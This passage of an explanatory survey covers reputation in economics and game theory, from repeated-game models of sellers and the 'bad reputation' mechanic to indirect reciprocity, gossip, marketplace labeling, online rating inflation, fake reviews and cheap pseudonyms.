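An established builder therefore gains 1 by cutting corners once and loses almost nothing, so he does it now and then. No single lapse reveals that he is the ordinary type, but over many years his kitchens fail more often than a craftsman's would, and homeowners with the full record work it out.

This does not contradict Levine and Fudenberg, whose guarantee concerns the value of a whole career, judged at its start. Cripps and colleagues study what eventually happens, at a time too distant to count much toward that value. In the example above, there is an equilibrium in which a patient builder averages more than 1.75 but almost certainly ends up cutting corners on every job, for homeowners who all order standard units, which leaves these late customers worse off.

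Since old firms do seem to keep good reputations, Cripps and colleagues suggest that something must keep renewing customers' doubts. In one such model, an inept firm may replace a competent one at any time without customers noticing. Customers never become certain about the firm, so a bad result always hurts it, and a competent firm keeps making an effort as long as the effort required is small enough. Without the risk of replacement, the effort stops, so a competent firm benefits from its customers' doubts.

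### What buyers can see

If customers have short memories, they never permanently learn a builder's type. Mailath and Samuelson present a simple case of a model by Qingmin Liu in which each homeowner knows only about the previous job, and at least half of all builders are craftsmen. After a careful job, the next homeowner trusts the builder, and an ordinary builder cuts corners. After a careless job, she knows that he is ordinary but still trusts him just under half the time, if his discount factor is 0.99. He then works carefully half the time until a careful job restores his record, and cuts corners again on the next job. In the long run he cuts corners on two jobs out of three, yet his average payoff is 2, the same as if he had always been honest.

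Longer but still limited memories also produce cycles in which the seller rebuilds a clean record and then takes advantage of it. Buyers who look only at totals do little better. In a model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, buyers count a seller's good and bad jobs but wrongly assume that ordinary sellers behave the same way on every job. A patient seller works carefully until buyers trust him, then cuts corners as often as he can without losing their trust.

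Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, considers buyers who see a few of the seller's recent sales and also what every earlier buyer chose. His examples are markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries, where buyers have expected poor quality for years. In his model, for any limited number of recent sales that each buyer can see, there are equilibria in which even a very patient seller gains nothing from a reputation.

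In the version with one recent sale, buyers begin by distrusting the seller but, in equilibrium, trust him permanently once any one of them has taken the risk of trusting him. The next buyer never takes that risk after a poor product and very rarely does after a good one. Even this tiny chance of lasting trust is enough to make a patient seller supply good products. Buyers' choices therefore depend so little on quality that others learn almost nothing from them, and trust takes so long to arrive that the delay cancels the seller's gain from it. Patience thus hurts the seller here, although it protects him in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem.

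Pei shows only that markets can get stuck this way. His remedy is for a regulator to inspect a small share of the products on sale and certify the good ones. The certificate must be impossible to forge, so that a buyer who sees one knows the product is good. Later buyers can then learn something from her purchase, even if they never saw the certificate. Telling buyers only which products failed the inspection does not work, because a product without a bad mark may not have been inspected.

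This assumes that a distrustful buyer still buys something. If homeowners who distrust the builder hire nobody, he has no way to prove himself. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game of this kind with an equilibrium in which no one ever buys, even though every buyer thinks the seller may be committed to high quality.

A seller may also go out of business before buyers come to trust him. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, a recent working paper, shows that if the players' own choices affect whether the game continues, reputation can be worthless even to a patient seller whose every action is visible. If each of the nine jobs without trust carried a 20 percent risk of bankruptcy, for example, only 13 percent of builders would survive them. The paper finds that reputation regains its value if buyers act only on their current beliefs about the seller's type and if good conduct, when fully rewarded,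 is worth its cost to him.

### When the wish to look good spoils the service

In all these models, a seller who wants to look good does better work, at least for a while. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed a case in which wanting to look good leads him to do worse work and lose all his business.

A car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, 1 for the right repair and −2 for the wrong one. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Customers see which repairs the mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed, and they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is bad.

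A tune-up proves that the mechanic is good. An engine replacement doubles the odds that he is bad, because a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so half the time. After eleven engine replacements in a row, customers would put the chance that he is bad above two-thirds, and nobody would hire him even if they expected a good mechanic to be honest.

Now suppose a good mechanic has replaced ten engines in a row, each of which needed replacing, and the next car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 now but proves that he is good, and he gets 1 on every later job. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives the discount factor above which he prefers the tune-up, which for these payoffs is

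(1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75.

The customer can foresee this. A good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine, so she loses half a unit on average either way. She does not hire him, and his career ends after ten engines instead of eleven. The same reasoning applies to the car before that, and so on back to the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though customers were 99.9 percent sure at the start that he was good.

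This extreme version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, a good mechanic may get some work, but Wolitzky reports that his average payoff still shrinks toward zero as he becomes more patient. Adding mechanics committed to honesty doesn't help unless they are far more common than the bad ones. Shorter memories don't solve the problem, according to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*. If customers see many recent repairs, the market still breaks down, and if they see few, they learn too little for the record to affect whom they hire. But Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided if customers also have long-run interests, as the owner of a taxi fleet would.

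In a model by Stephen Morris, an unbiased adviser avoids recommendations that a biased adviser would make, even when those recommendations are right, because she wants people to trust her later.

Customers can also reward the wrong conduct. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that car owners were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand from customers in general also varied with a firm's failure rate. An inspector who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, even when a car's exhaust harms people who are not his customers.

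## How word of a person's conduct reaches strangers

The models in the last section mostly assume that homeowners know something about how a builder treated earlier customers. They usually learn this from people who have dealt with him. This knowledge matters most when strangers meet only once and neither can return a favor or a slight.

Suppose builders often take jobs in distant towns. One of them arrives without a cement mixer and asks a local builder to lend his. Lending causes the owner 1 unit of trouble and saves the borrower 4, but the borrower leaves next week and will never repay him. The owner may lend anyway if other builders will hear of it and one of them will help him when he is away from home. The biologist Richard Alexander called this *indirect reciprocity*, helping those who are known to have helped others. Every builder is sometimes the owner and sometimes the borrower,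 unlike the case where a single long-lived seller serves a stream of passing customers.

### How many people must know

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how far word must travel for this to pay. Suppose other builders refuse anyone they know to have refused others, and give everyone else the benefit of the doubt. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit of being helped, and *q* the probability that an owner knows the record of the person asking. A builder who lends when asked, and later needs help himself, ends up with

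*b* − *c*.

A builder who always refuses pays nothing and still gets help from owners who haven't heard about him, which is worth

(1 − *q*)*b*.

Lending pays if *b* − *c* is larger than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to

*q* > *c* / *b*.

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, lending does better than refusing only if the owner knows the borrower's record in more than one encounter in four. If the owner knows it in half of encounters, a lender gets 3 and a refuser gets 2. If the owner knows it in only one in ten, the lender still gets 3 but the refuser gets 3.6. Nowak and Sigmund note that this resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favors helping a relative if the degree of kinship exceeds *c*/*b*. Here the probability of knowing the borrower's record takes the place of kinship.

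That condition is necessary but not sufficient. A builder must also have enough encounters ahead of him for a good name to be worth having. In a model with random pairings, in which a builder is equally likely to be owner or borrower each time, the average number of encounters must exceed

(*bq* + *c*) / (*bq* − *c*).

With the same costs, that is 3 encounters if half of the owners are informed and 11 if three in ten are. Enough owners must also act on what they know. If only some builders check records and the rest never lend to anyone, a refuser loses help only when he meets an owner who checks records and knows his. Over a long series of encounters, the share of informed owners multiplied by the share who check must then exceed one quarter. If half of owners are informed, more than half must check, so a few scrupulous builders cannot get the practice started.

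Eyewitnesses alone cannot sustain the practice of helping people with a clean record for long as a community grows, because a smaller share of its members sees each act. In one set of simulations, about ten bystanders saw each act, and help gave the recipient ten times what the helper gave up. Over many generations, strategies that helped people with a clean record made up 90 percent of a group of 20, 47 percent of a group of 50 and 18 percent of a group of 100.

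Cooperation also rose and fell in the simulations. Once nearly everyone had a good reputation, people who helped without checking records did as well as people who checked, and the number of unconditional helpers drifted upward by chance. People who refused to help could then do well among them, until people who checked records spread again.

### Why refusing a cheat needs an excuse

Nowak and Sigmund's main model uses *image scoring*, in which an owner's standing goes up when he helps and down when he refuses, no matter who asks. An owner who won't lend his mixer to a notorious refuser saves 1. But if half of the builders hear about it and hold it against him the next time he needs help, he loses 2 on average. He is better off lending the mixer, and if every owner reasons this way, nobody punishes refusers and a good record brings no advantage.

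Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argued that using image scoring would not be in an individual's interest, although it had done best in simulations of small groups. Mistakes add to the problem. If an owner's mixer breaks down on the morning he promised to lend it, he gets a bad name. The next owner who turns him away gets one too, as does anyone who then turns that owner away. *A tale of two defectors* shows that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once such errors are possible.

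The same paper shows that a rule called *standing*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, can sustain it. Under this rule, observers consider whom a person refused to help, and refusing someone with a bad reputation does not harm his own. Under a stricter related rule, *stern judging*, observers also condemn people who help a cheat.

| What the owner does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
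|---|---|---|---|
| Lends to a reputable builder | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a reputable builder | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a known refuser | Bad | Good | Good |
| Lends to a known refuser | Good | Good | Bad |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule of this kind that works. Sigmund (2012) explains in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* that an observer may consider whether the owner helped, whether the borrower had a good name, and whether the owner already had one. These three factors combine into eight possible situations, and a rule labels each one good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Only eight of them can keep a whole population cooperating, and theorists call these the *leading eight*.

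All eight rules agree that helping a reputable person is good, that refusing one is bad, and that a reputable owner who refuses a cheat keeps his good name. They differ on whether it is good or bad for a reputable owner to help a cheat, for a cheat to help a cheat, and for a cheat to refuse a cheat. Two possible verdicts on each of these three situations give 2³ = 8 rules. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since described every rule of this kind that is stable even when people make mistakes, for communities that share one opinion of each member. The leading eight are among them.

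The eight are stable in that nobody gains by acting differently from the rest, but people who judge others differently may do just as well. When Sigmund mixed stern judges with followers of simple standing, neither group drove out the other.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone in a community holds the same opinion of each member. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Each of their simulated players kept a private list of who was good and bad, saw 90 percent of other players' encounters, and misread 5 percent of those.

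The effects of a single misjudgment can spread. Suppose one owner wrongly believes that a generous builder is a cheat and turns him away. The owner thinks he has acted rightly, but everyone else sees him refuse a man in good standing and thinks less of the owner. Some of them then turn the owner away, and people who missed the original incident wonder why.

Stern judging works badly when observers disagree about people's reputations. An owner lends to people he thinks good and refuses people he thinks bad, so a stern observer approves of him only if she shares his opinion of the borrower. Each disagreement therefore produces more, and players end up assigning reputations at random. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that natural selection favors this rule, and they admired its lack of ambiguity.

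Hilbe and colleagues then had each of the eight rules compete in a population of 50 with people who always help and people who never do. Players tended to copy whoever was doing well, and help was worth five times its cost. Four of the eight rules, including stern judging and simple standing, were in use less than 1 percent of the time. Under these four, a cheat who refuses to help another cheat gains a good reputation, so people who never help anyone can improve their reputations by refusing one another. When such people made up a third of the population, followers of the four rules considered 31 to 50 percent of them good.

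Another rule survived half the time, but only because its followers came to think badly of everyone and helped nobody. Two more survived 24 and 30 percent of the time. Only *consistent standing* did well, surviving 89 percent of the time. Under this rule, only one action earns a good name in each situation, so a reputable person must refuse to help a cheat, while a cheat can regain a good name by helping another cheat. Even so, the overall rate of helping rarely exceeded 65 percent.

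These players judged more harshly than people usually do, because one act could turn a good reputation into a bad one. Sigmund notes that people who have seen someone behave well for years usually forgive a single lapse, or assume that the other person deserved it. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, a later paper, lets observers give graded scores instead of judging others only as good or bad, and finds that this can restore stability. The players also never spoke to one another. Hilbe and colleagues expect that some of the failed rules would work if people could share their opinions of others.

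### What gossip adds

*Gossip* here means telling someone about a third person who is absent or doesn't know what is being said. It can help by informing more owners of a borrower's record, which raises *q*, and by making owners who talk to one another more likely to agree about the borrower.

The basic mechanism works in the laboratory even without gossip. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested eight groups of ten Swiss students. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that nobody could repay them directly. In each of six rounds, a student could give up 2 francs so that another received 4, after seeing every choice the other had made as a giver. Sigmund lists this among many experiments showing that indirect reciprocity works. He adds that many participants seem to consider only whether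 a person gave, not whom they refused, perhaps because considering both is tiring. People may therefore use a rule that theorists consider unstable.

With 2 francs given and 4 received, at least half of the givers had to be informed, and all of them were. Outside the laboratory, people more often rely on someone else's account of what happened. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on such accounts with 240 participants. One person divided a sum with a second, who in some sessions could send an evaluation to a third. The third person then decided how far to trust the first. According to *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, laboratory research shows that people gossip about how cooperative others have been, and that this gossip changes reputations and increases cooperation.

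Hilbe and colleagues cite a more troubling result: gossip greatly changed what people believed even when they had all witnessed the same event, and it aligned their later behavior. This effect would resolve the disagreements in the simulations, but it could also lead a group to agree on something false.

How much falsehood the system can bear follows from the earlier calculation. Suppose a share *e* of reports are wrong, so that some informed owners think a lender is a refuser and the reverse. Lending then pays only if

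*q* > *c* / (*b*(1 − 2*e*)).

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, the share of owners who must be informed rises from 25 percent to about 31 percent if one report in ten is wrong, and to 50 percent if one in four is. If more than three in eight are wrong, lending isn't worthwhile even when every owner is informed.

The accuracy of gossip is hard to measure in daily life because researchers seldom see the conduct it describes. Gossipers' motives offer some guide. A builder, for example, has a reason to invent stories about a rival for the same jobs. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as a punishment that takes little effort and suits people who cannot confront a freeloader themselves, though it is risky if the target finds out who talked. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports that talk by itself is not enough. In *A unified framework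 of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) describe two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable.

### When a firm keeps the record

In a large market, a firm can collect reports from people who would never meet and pass them on. Credit bureaus did this for lenders in nineteenth-century America, and Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) call them a prerequisite for the spread of industry over long distances. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, they examine whether a firm that broadcasts reputations has any reason to be honest. They model an online marketplace that takes a commission on each sale and labels every seller good or bad.

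An honest seller delivers the goods, which earns the seller and the buyer *r* each, a number below 1. A cheat takes the money and delivers nothing, so the cheat gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The marketplace takes a commission *k* from the seller either way. It labels a share *a* of honest sellers good, and mistakenly labels a smaller share *m* of cheats good. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. Trade survives only if honest sellers make more from their labels than cheats do:

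*a*(*r* − *k*) > *m*(1 − *k*).

Cheats never quite disappear unless the marketplace recognizes every honest seller. If they became very rare, buyers would stop bothering with the labels, and cheating would pay again. The market settles where buying from a seller labeled bad is exactly a fair gamble, which makes the honest share of sellers

(1 − *m*) / (*r*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *m*).

In one of their examples, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin set *r* at 0.85 and *k* at 0.72. If the marketplace also recognizes 90 percent of honest sellers, the results depend on *m* as follows:

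| Cheats labeled good | Cheats among sellers | Sales per 100 visits | Buyer's average gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6% | 91.5 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 12.4% | 91.9 | 0.62 |
| More than 42% | Trade collapses | 0 | 0 |

The marketplace earns slightly more when it lets cheats pass, because it collects a commission on fraudulent sales too. But buyers then lose about a tenth of their gain, and the marketplace moves close to the point where trade collapses.

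A marketplace is more tempted to mislabel sellers when accuracy costs money. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin assume that a marketplace gets some natural level of accuracy for free, perhaps by publishing customer feedback. It can lower that accuracy for free but must pay to raise it. Under many of the settings they tried, the most profitable policy was to pay to recognize more honest sellers while letting more cheats pass as honest than would naturally. If the marketplace can also set its commission, it tends to choose a high one. This hurts honest sellers most, because they earn less per sale, so the marketplace often has to label cheats more accurately to keep honest sellers from losing out. The result benefits buyers at the expense of sellers.

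Measuring how much real marketplaces distort their records requires evidence about star ratings. The model leaves out competing marketplaces, fake reviews and reputations that build up over time. It also fits a credit bureau poorly. A bureau that sells reports to lenders earns no commission on a bad loan, so it has less reason to flatter borrowers. But borrowers are not its customers, so it may have little reason to correct a mistake that makes an honest borrower look bad.

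## Ratings in online markets and why they rise

Most online marketplaces keep sellers' records as ratings. After a trade, the buyer can rate the seller, and the marketplace combines the seller's ratings into a score that later buyers see before choosing. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) examines such a system at a large online labor market, where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. Employers rate each job from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including skill, communication and keeping to schedule. The site combines these into one rating and averages it over the freelancer's past jobs, giving more weight to expensive ones. It displays the score for the last six months most prominently, presumably to keep freelancers from relying on an old record, as the seller with forgetful customers did in the reputation models.

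### What a good record is worth

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good record is worth by working with an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual identity, by 8.1 percent of the selling price.

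A rough calculation shows how much honesty this premium can buy. Suppose the dealer could take a buyer's money, send nothing, and lose the premium on every later sale. He gains at most the price of one lot. If he stays honest, he earns an extra 0.081 of that price on each later lot, so honesty pays if

0.081 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) > 1,

where *δ* is his discount factor. It must be above about 0.925. A dealer who gives future sales their full weight needs at least 13 more of them. Someone who sells postcards every week will pass that test, but someone clearing out an attic may not. The premium is also what a seller gives up by starting again under a new name.

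The calculation assumes that one cheated buyer can destroy the premium, which may be too optimistic. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, an earlier version of the study, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) also compared new identities with and without negative ratings and found that one or two negative ratings had no effect on price. But new sellers had no premium to lose, so the result doesn't show what a complaint would cost an established dealer.

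Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time in a 2010 study. Johnen and Ng (2023), in *Ratings & Reciprocity*, cite it among the evidence that sellers collect good ratings early and raise their prices later, and that weaker sellers are less likely to keep their ratings up. Good ratings also go with higher sales. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, tracked 141,138 eBay sellers who first listed an item in March 2011. After a year, their ratings were 91.7 percent positive on average, while the busiest 5 percent averaged 97.8 percent. Good ratings may have brought the busiest sellers more customers, or careful sellers may get both more customers and better ratings.

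### Higher scores and lower standards

A score helps buyers choose only if good and bad sellers have different scores. On many sites, nearly all scores are excellent. At least half of eBay's sellers have 100 percent positive ratings, and a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.2 percent. Passengers gave five stars on nearly 90 percent of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017.

Scores on the labor market used to vary much more, but within six years the share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from about a third to 85 percent. Filippas and colleagues found that average ratings had also risen on four other marketplaces: a rival labor market, a home-sharing site, a site for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a service that sends customers a nearby provider.

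Some of this rise could reflect better service, since weak freelancers leave and the remaining ones gain experience. *Reputation inflation* is the part that comes from raters becoming more lenient. To separate the two, the researchers used the comments that employers wrote alongside their stars as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later reviews. If an employer in 2016 gave five stars but wrote the sort of comment that used to come with four, the researchers counted the extra star as inflation.

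Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) estimated in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an early version of the study, that lower standards caused at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in ratings. Their estimate in a later draft, *Reputation Inflation* (2020), is higher.

| Version and reviews used for training | Average rating, start to end | End rating predicted from comments | Share of rise from lower standards |
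|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, earliest quarter | 3.75 to 4.84 | 4.45 | 36% |
| 2017, middle of 2008 | 3.75 to 4.84 | 4.32 | 48% |
| 2020 | 3.96 to 4.86 | 4.25 | 68% |

The exact share depends on which reviews and jobs the researchers used. A comparison of nearly identical sentences, which needs no prediction program, gives a lower figure. Ratings given with these sentences were 0.10 stars higher in 2015 than in 2008, about 30 percent of the overall rise between those years. That comparison leaves out 2007, when ratings rose fastest. But ratings could rise much more for individual phrases. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

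All these methods assume that words keep their meaning over time. If written praise has inflated too, the methods underestimate rating inflation. Written praise can certainly be exaggerated, as when one employer described a freelancer's work as the "most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development".

### Why raters are kinder in public

In April 2013 the labor market also began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and told them their answers would stay private. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or less during the same period. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 percent publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating.

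The site later replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. In March 2015 it began showing each freelancer's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new scores, so a freelancer could not normally tell who had given which score. Private scores started to climb at once. Filippas and colleagues report that they rose by 0.24 points, while the change in employers' written comments predicted a rise of only 0.12.

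Fear of revenge is a poor explanation for the rise in private scores, since employers were still nearly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers mainly wanted to avoid harming a freelancer's prospects. They also suggest that freelancers may have pressured employers by telling them the private score now mattered.

Their model of a rater's choice shows how much this kindness can distort a record. Suppose half of all builders are good and do satisfactory work on 80 percent of jobs, while the rest do so on 20 percent. Homeowners give each job a good or a bad mark. A builder's next customer pays him an amount equal to the chance of satisfactory work, given his last mark. If everyone rates honestly, that chance is 0.68 after a good mark and 0.32 after a bad one, so a bad mark lowers his next payment by 0.36.

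A dissatisfied homeowner gets some benefit *b* from telling the truth, but she also feels a share *c* of the builder's loss *L*, either as guilt or because he complains to her. She gives a bad mark only if

*b* > *cL*.

Suppose *b* is 0.09 and *c* is spread evenly among homeowners from 0 to 1. If a bad mark causes the builder a loss of 0.36, only homeowners who feel less than a quarter of that loss are willing to be honest. As the others stop giving bad marks, a good mark becomes weaker evidence of good work, so the builder loses less from a bad mark and more homeowners are willing to be honest. The market settles when 40 percent of dissatisfied homeowners are honest and a bad mark causes a loss of 0.225. At that point 80 percent of marks are good, although only half of the jobs were.

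This explains why scores end up too high, but not why they keep climbing, because under this explanation bad marks hurt builders less as raters become kinder. Filippas and colleagues suggest that in real markets, by contrast, a once-ordinary rating starts to hurt the person who receives it as the average rises, so raters avoid giving it. That seems to require a scale with several steps, on which four stars can go from respectable to alarming.

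### Retaliation and silence

Some raters fear revenge. In a survey of employers on the online labor market, 20 percent had felt pressure to leave more positive public ratings. On eBay, sellers could answer a buyer's bad rating with one of their own until eBay abolished negative ratings of buyers. In 2016, Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl studied the change and found, according to Filippas and colleagues, that eBay's ratings became more informative and its buyers more satisfied.

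One-sided ratings suit eBay because a seller who has been paid needs to know little about the buyer, but a homeowner who lets strangers stay in her house needs to know how they behaved elsewhere. Sites where both sides need a record can use *simultaneous reveal*, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the time limit has passed. In an Airbnb experiment with this system, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2 percent. The labor market had used simultaneous reveal from the start, with a 14-day limit, and its scores rose anyway. Simultaneous reveal prevents retaliation by rating, but a freelancer can still complain by email and an employer can still feel guilty.

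Public replies may also discourage reviewers. Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews once they began replying, perhaps because guests avoided short complaints they could not defend. But Judith Chevalier and colleagues argue that replies encourage negative reviews by making reviewers think someone is listening.

Many dissatisfied customers leave no public rating. In 2015 Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay buyers are reluctant to share bad experiences, and the labor market's private scores show the same pattern more directly. About four in ten employers who gave a freelancer a private score of 5 or less also left a public rating, compared with about eight in ten of those who gave a 10. A site that averages only the ratings it receives therefore leaves out many of the worst jobs.

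### What a buyer can still learn

Suppose a homeowner thinks a builder is equally likely to be good or bad. Good builders get top marks on 95 percent of jobs and bad ones on 40 percent. Each top mark multiplies the odds that he is good by

0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375,

so after four in a row the odds are about 32 to 1, and she can be 97 percent sure of him. If raters become lax and give bad builders top marks on 80 percent of jobs, each mark multiplies the odds by only about 1.19. She now needs 18 top marks in a row to pass 95 percent. The service hasn't changed, but the record takes more than four times as long to show who is good.

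Something like this seems to have happened on the labor market. Filippas and colleagues separated the variation in ratings into differences between freelancers and noise, and found that the share due to noise rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016. This assumes that freelancers' abilities remained equally spread out. If the worst freelancers had left, the rest would have been more alike, and the noise share would have risen even without lax ratings.

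Hui and colleagues are much more optimistic about eBay. They estimate that buyers can correctly classify a new seller as high or low quality 95 percent of the time after 25 sales, about 17 of them rated. They combined eBay's records with a survey of 1,000 online shoppers, who thought on average that 69 percent of new sellers were high quality. The shoppers expected a good experience on 88 percent of purchases from high-quality sellers and 49 percent of purchases from low-quality sellers.

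Buyers in their model learn this fast because they also learn from missing ratings. Hui and colleagues estimate that a buyer's baseline chance of leaving a rating is 74 percent after a good experience and 7 percent after a bad one. At those rates, about 34 percent of a high-quality seller's sales go unrated, compared with 60 percent of a low-quality seller's. A missing rating therefore hurts a seller's reputation almost exactly as much as a positive rating helps it.

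Buyers who see only the percentage of positive ratings learn much less. At the same baseline rates, a high-quality seller's ratings would be 98.7 percent positive and a low-quality seller's 90.6 percent. A buyer who initially thought the two types equally likely and ignored unrated sales would need about 35 positive ratings in a row to be 95 percent sure that a seller was high-quality. If the site instead counted positive ratings as a share of all sales, the sellers would score about 65 and 36 percent, which are much easier to tell apart. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a record can hold plenty of information that the displayed score leaves out.

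Most small sellers would take a long time to prove themselves even if every buyer left an honest rating, because they make so few sales. Sellers who started in March 2011 averaged 24 sales in their first year, but the busiest 5% made most of those sales, and the rest averaged about eight.

Ratings also affect later ratings. Hui and colleagues studied negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later withdrew. While such a rating was displayed, other buyers became more likely to leave negative ratings, even if they had made their purchase before it appeared. Worse service after the mistaken rating therefore cannot explain the effect. The first complaint seems to make the next one easier, particularly for inexperienced buyers and when the seller has few positive ratings. A mistaken rating can thus prompt honest complaints that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

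### Ratings that sellers pay for

A seller can also earn good ratings by charging less. In Johnen and Ng's model, a buyer leaves a good rating if the price is far enough below what she considers fair to make up for the effort of rating. Suppose buyers think it fair to pay 60 percent of what a lamp is worth to them, and a saving of 0.4 below that price is just enough to make up for the effort. A lamp worth 10 then gets a good rating at any price up to 5.6, and a poor lamp worth 4 gets one at any price up to 2. The seller of the poor lamp can accept a low price now, collect the rating, and charge the next buyer more. Johnen and Ng call this *ratings harvesting*.

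If the site introduces one-click rating that takes no effort, the poor lamp can earn a good rating at a price of 2.4 instead of 2. Because harvesting now requires a smaller price cut, more poor sellers do it, and buyers see more ratings but learn less from them. Johnen and Ng cite an experiment by Cabral and Lingfang Li in which paying buyers $1 for any rating, good or bad, reduced negative ratings by 22 percent. Rules that forbid payment only for *positive* ratings would not cover such payments. Buyers do not always lose from harvesting, however, because they get the lamp at a low price in the meantime.

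Other sellers write the reviews themselves or buy them. In 2014, Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier studied fake hotel reviews by comparing reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers can post, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone can. Michael Luca and Zervas studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had flagged as suspicious. These reviews became more common over time, and restaurants used them to promote themselves and to harm competitors.

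Reputation inflation reduces the number of fake ratings a bad seller needs to look like a good one. If a good builder gets top marks on 95 percent of his jobs, a bad builder who gets them on 40 percent needs 11 fake top marks for every real rating to match him. If lax raters give the bad builder top marks on 80 percent of his jobs, he needs only three.

Laws against fake reviews have become stricter. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. Regulators and sites still have to find the fakes, and language models make that harder because a seller can now generate hundreds of reviews that sound different from one another without paying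 people to write them.

Language models don't make purchases cheaper, though. On eBay a rating has to come from a transaction, so a seller who wants a hundred fake ratings has to stage a hundred sales. The labor market weights each rating by the value of the job, which makes small staged jobs nearly useless. Machine-written reviews are therefore likely to do the most damage on sites that let anyone post. They could also undermine the method that Filippas and colleagues used to detect inflation, because it depends on real customers' written opinions of the work.

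## What happens when a bad name can be dropped

Online sellers can often escape a bad rating by opening a new account, which may take a few minutes. The builder could also close his firm and reopen under another name, but he would have to register a company and repaint his van. A name that someone can replace with little or no effort or expense is called a *cheap pseudonym*. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much honesty is possible when people can easily replace their names.

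The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that a woman had gained sympathy in an online eating-disorder group by telling false stories about her life. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, who also banished her. Later, in another group, she claimed to be dying of AIDS. In another case, someone who said she was a 15-year-old girl deceived about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterward the group began checking that its members really were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

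### Why newcomers have to pay

Suppose the members of a swap site trade by mail. Each round, the site pairs them at random, and each member either sends what they promised or sends nothing. If both send, each gains 1. If only one sends, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If neither sends, both get 0. After each round, a share *α* of the members leaves and the same number of new members joins. Everyone can see what each account has done, but not who owns it.

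If members cannot change their names, they can stay honest by following a simple rule: each member cheats anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and deals honestly with everyone else. A cheat gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round if he is still there. If a fraction *α* of members leave each round, his average loss is 2(1 − *α*). When a tenth leave, that is 1.8, which is more than he gained. Mistakes do little harm, since members still average at least 0.98 if they do the opposite of what they intend 1 percent of the time.

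If people can change names at will, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. He then gains by cheating unless newcomers are worse off than established members. In the rule that Friedman and Resnick call *paying your dues*, established members are honest with one another but cheat newcomers with probability *q*. Newcomers must still be honest, and they become established after one round.

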